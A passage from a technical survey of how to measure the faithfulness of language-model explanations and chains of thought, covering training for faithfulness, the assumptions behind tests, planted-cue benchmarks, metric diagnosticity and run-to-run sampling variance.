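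First they used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But the models' explanations still tended to be generic and to leave out the words the models could now identify as influential.

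Reinforcement learning worked better. The model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential word or left out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. A model that always copied the whole question, or never mentioned the word, would get the reward only half the time. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If a model mentions half the inserted words, a correlation of 0.54 means its mentions are right about 77% of the time.

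The models didn't start copying more of the question, but their explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues note that shorter explanations reduce the risk of a wrong mention but may also leave out context that a reader needs. What the models learned hardly transferred to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama's correlation was 0.18 on hints such as a teacher's opinion. Qwen showed no transfer to hints, and training on hints didn't help either model with random words.

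The researchers also identified the influential words only once, before training. Training can change which words affect a model's answers, so the model may have learned to explain the decisions it made before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could be an artefact of this. A better version would retest each word's influence at every step.

Somov and colleagues trained models for the other kind of faithfulness, in which the answer depends on the written reasoning. They showed Qwen 3 8B pairs of responses to an edited intermediate step and trained it to prefer the one that followed the edit. F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the grading task and from 0.30 to 0.37 on the programming task. On checking claims, accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the model's answers agreed with its written steps more often (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but it was no more likely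 to change an answer when someone changed those steps (F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29).

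## How can a test of faithfulness itself be tested?

Training a model to score well on a test of faithfulness, as Cheah and colleagues and Somov and colleagues did, only makes sense if the test measures faithfulness. This is hard to check, since researchers would normally try a test on cases where they already know the right answer, but they need explanations because they don't know how the model reached its prediction.

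People can't tell us which explanations are faithful, because they can judge only plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging explanations by how much they help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would still misrepresent how the model reached its answers.

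### Three assumptions behind the tests

Existing tests get around the problem by assuming something about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, and left open whether they are true:

1. The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
2. The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
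3. The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Researchers have used the first assumption to reject methods that give different explanations for two models with identical outputs. Lyu and colleagues object, using two sorting algorithms as an example. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place, so 2, 3, 1 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and puts it in order among the earlier ones, so 2, 3, 1 doesn't change until the 1 moves to the front. The two programs are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input. But a correct description of selection sort would mention the list 1, 3, 2, which never occurs in insertion sort. A method that had to describe both programs the same way would be wrong about at least one.

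Lyu and colleagues argue against the second assumption by imagining two pictures of a cat that differ only in fur length. A model might label both "cat" with similar confidence, but rely on the body shape in one and the ears in the other. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found real examples with a two-part sentiment model. The first part selects 20% of the words, and the second part predicts the label from those words alone. The researchers replaced a few words in each sentence with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they replaced 10% of the words, they found a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection for 31.8% of sentences. This rose to 50.5% when they replaced 20%. These results show that a method can be right to explain two nearly identical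 sentences differently, though not how often ordinary rewording changes what a model relies on, because the researchers searched for extreme cases.

The film review with "great" and "love" is a counterexample to the third assumption, because the effect of deleting either word depends on whether the other is still there. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a large language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and so still predict a sentiment for a text with no sentiment words left.

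Half of the model assumption holds for a deterministic model, because the same process always gives the same output for the same input. If an explanation implies a different output from the one the model gave, it must be wrong somewhere. The other half, that the same outputs imply the same process, is false, so even a complete table of a model's inputs and outputs would not be enough to determine which process produced them. Changing the input can refute an explanation or show that a word affected the output, but finding out how the model got from that word to its answer requires evidence from inside the model.

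### Six kinds of test

Lyu and colleagues sort existing tests into six families. "White-box" is their name for tests with a known answer.

| Family | What the researcher checks | Lyu and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | Does the explanation meet a condition that every faithful explanation should meet? | Recommended |
| Predictive power | Does it help an observer predict the model's answers? | Recommended, but not with people as observers |
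| White-box | Does it match an answer that the researcher built into the data or the model? | Recommended |
| Robustness | Do similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations? | Not recommended, because the model's reasoning may really differ |
| Perturbation-based | Does the output change most when the supposedly important parts change? | Widely used, but needs caution |
| Human perception | Does it match the reasons people would give? | Measures plausibility |

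One axiomatic test is to replace a model's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes, as it should. Lyu and colleagues prefer the first three families of tests because they depend less on doubtful assumptions about how models reason. They advise using more than one test, since most check only a necessary condition. For example, an explanation method that ignored the model's weights would fail the random-weights test, but a method that passed could still be wrong in other ways.

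Ju and colleagues illustrate the problem with judging explanations by human reasons. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. BERT still gave the same answer in 64.0% of all cases, and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question little weight, which most people would consider absurd.

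### Scores that favour similar methods

Measuring a word's importance by editing the input is itself an explanation method, yet perturbation-based scores such as comprehensiveness treat the effect of one kind of edit as the true importance of the words. If the test deletes a single word, its result is the importance that leave-one-out, one of the oldest explanation methods, would assign to that word. The test then measures how closely another method agrees with leave-one-out.

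Ju and colleagues showed that they could make any of three explanation methods score best by changing how the test edits the input. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output. Marg replaces a word with others that are likely in that place according to BERT. HEDGE scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence. The table gives their scores on a sentiment task, where higher is better. The first two tests change the words that a method ranks as important, and the third blanks out those it ranks as unimportant, so scores are comparable only within a column.

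| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced | Unimportant words blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores highest on the test that most resembles it, though Marg's lead of 0.013 is small. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such scores to compare methods at all. That goes too far for someone who wants to know what happens when certain words are deleted, because leave-one-out measures this directly for single words. The scores mislead when a researcher presents the top-scoring method as the most faithful in general.

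### Explanations that give away the answer

In a test of predictive power, an explanation can help the observer just by giving away the model's answer. Lyu and colleagues call this label leakage. In natural language inference, for example, an explanation that contains "not" probably accompanies the label "contradiction". An explanation could even consist of only the label.

If the observer is another model, it may pick up signals that people would miss, such as a punctuation mark that tends to go with one label. A powerful observer may also work out the label without help, so the explanation can do little to improve its guesses. Human observers may fail because they don't understand a faithful explanation, or because they give the right answer to the question instead of predicting the model's answer.

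Lyu and colleagues describe three remedies:

- **Give leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight.** Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the label and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other ten raise it by 2. The ordinary average gain is 27.2 points, but averaging the two groups gives 16. This doesn't help if nearly every explanation leaks.
- **Show the explanations only while the observer is learning.** The observer then has to predict the model's answers to new questions without them.
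- **Count only information that isn't already in the question or the answer.** If a model answers "enjoy nature" when asked why people go hiking, "people go hiking to enjoy nature" earns nothing. An explanation that says what hiking involves does better.

They don't want to reject every explanation that leaks the answer, because it is hard to explain a contradiction without using negative words. Asking about a related case, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did, also limits leakage, because the explanation was written for a different question.

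### Planting the only useful cue

In Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, the researchers altered a dataset so that they would know which words a successful model had used:

1. Take 12,000 beer reviews and label each one positive or negative at random. Nothing in the text now predicts the label.
2. In the reviews labelled positive, change every "a", "an" and "the" to "the". In those labelled negative, change them all to "a".
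3. Train a model on 10,000 of the reviews and test it on 1,000 others.
4. Apply an explanation method, and calculate what share of the total importance it gives to the articles:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the articles / Σ |sᵢ| over all words

Here sᵢ is the importance score of word i. A model that ignores the articles can only guess, and the chance of guessing at least 550 of 1,000 labels correctly is about one in a thousand. The trained model was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. A good explanation should therefore give them a share close to 1.

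Articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average. The model was recurrent, so neighbouring words may have carried the cue, as in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment. Even so, a reader using the weights to find out which words mattered would have learned almost nothing.

Models that first select some words and then predict from those alone did much better, selecting the articles almost perfectly in most settings. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by planting the cue in only one half of each review and putting a randomly chosen article throughout the other half. One type, trained by reinforcement learning, missed some of the useful articles and selected useless ones instead.

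The random labels are essential because a model could otherwise predict the label without using the intended cue. An earlier test used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label, and its designers assumed that an accurate model must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could do well with the background alone, the animal alone or both. A model can also use the absence of a cue. It might check only for "the" and label any review without it negative, so the researchers counted the articles in both kinds of review.

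Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a method will work on an ordinary model. The planted cue is a single, perfect signal, whereas a real review contains many weak and overlapping ones. The model trained on random labels also differs from the model someone wants to explain.

Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, on photographs of birds, shows how the known answer becomes less precise as the data become more natural. They kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then planted a cue that perfectly matched the new labels. If importance means Shapley values for a model's accuracy, a perfect model's share for the planted cue must satisfy

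share ≥ 1.5 − r

With random labels, r = 0.5 and the share has to be 1. With the original labels, r = 1 and any share from 0.5 to 1 is acceptable, because the model might be using the bird as well as the cue. An ordinary dataset has no planted cue, so it doesn't provide even this lower limit.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also tests whether explanation methods can find planted cues in text. Some versions of popular methods that researchers had dismissed as inferior outperformed the supposedly superior ones, so a ranking from one test may not hold on another. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before each real use of an explanation method, developers train models guaranteed to use known features and check that the method finds them.

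### Scoring the metrics

Known answers can also be used to test the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks two explanations correctly:

D(F) = P(metric F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

It is hard to find pairs of explanations for which researchers already know which one is more faithful. For importance scores, they can compare a method's output with random numbers, but random text would be too obviously meaningless to test metrics for written explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore changed what the models believed about the world. They gave one copy of a model the information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked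 whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A metric passes if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

The evaluation covered seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows diagnosticity on two of the tasks, with a random baseline of 0.5. The first four metrics alter a chain of thought and measure how the probability of the answer changes.

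| Metric | Fact-checking: Qwen | Fact-checking: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Add a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP on the reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Ask an observer to predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
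| Insert a word | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No metric beat the baseline for every model and task. Paraphrasing beat it most reliably, with a statistically significant advantage in five of eight cases. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than the baseline. The four metrics tested on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently perform better than on smaller ones.

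The tests in the last two rows give coarse results, so the two explanations in a pair can easily tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Their very poor scores therefore don't mean that they usually favour the wrong explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the dots test by whether Qwen's answer changed, instead of by the change in probability, the test's result on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They recommend using the change in probability, but part of its advantage probably comes from the formula counting ties as failures.

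The known answers are also less certain than they seem. The researchers checked their edits by testing whether an edited model gave the text of the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the text of the other one. It did in nearly every fact-checking pair, but in fewer than half of the pairs for a third task, on analogies. Passing this check shows that the model has taken in the new information, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. Fact-checking offers some further evidence, because the edit should turn a "yes" into a "no". In the counting task, the right number is the same before and after the edit, so the answer can't show whether the model used the new information.

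*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead compares metrics by how well they agree with reference labels for chains of thought, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, the metric that adds mistakes to the reasoning scored 29.6 for GPT-4o but 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The metric that cuts the reasoning short scored −10.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Random guessing scored −15.3 for Llama, so small differences mean little.

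Human labels are an awkward standard because people can't see the process they are labelling. They can also be hard to use. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that one benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, although the labels were sound.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead checks whether its metrics rank two models in the order expected from what their reasoning states. All the metrics found a significant difference between the models, but one that measures whether the reasoning is necessary by blocking attention ranked them in the reverse order. This is a weak test for the metrics that passed, since a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

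*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training a model on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on others. Among four metrics that alter the chain of thought, it did in 96 of 144 cases. Another metric measures whether the model's answer changes after it unlearns the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning. Training on that metric improved scores on the other kinds of metric in 47 of 55 cases, so Sun and colleagues consider it the better training target.

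These results show that the metrics overlap, but what they share may not be faithfulness. A model whose answers were easier to disturb would score higher on the unlearning test and on most tests that damage the reasoning, regardless of whether its explanations were faithful. It would score lower on paraphrasing tests, where a stable answer counts as faithful. Sun and colleagues found that gains did not transfer consistently between paraphrasing and adding mistakes, which fits this interpretation.

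Metrics can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of those chains that could be given the unlearning test passed it.

### Different answers from run to run

Language models often choose each word at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, two runs on the same question will give different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. A researcher who inserts a word before the second run could easily conclude that the word caused a change that would have happened anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore advise against treating a single run as definitive.

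Always choosing the most probable word removes most of this variation, but then the test covers only one of the many explanations that the model might have written. To see how much this matters, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took 128 samples for each question with a hint. It estimates the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

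Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 samples mention the hint, the chance of drawing at least one that does is 20% with one draw and 1 − 56/252, or 78%, with five.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly helped. The paper takes the first result as a sign that many explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The measurements are approximate because another language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and its judgments matched the researchers' labels only 80% of the time.

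A user normally sees one explanation, which is no more informative even if another sample would have mentioned the hint. One sample may also depend on the hint more than another, because once two samples differ by a word, the model generates the rest of each from different text. A better test would run the original and altered questions many times each, compare the two sets of answers, and report how often a single explanation mentions what caused the answers to differ.
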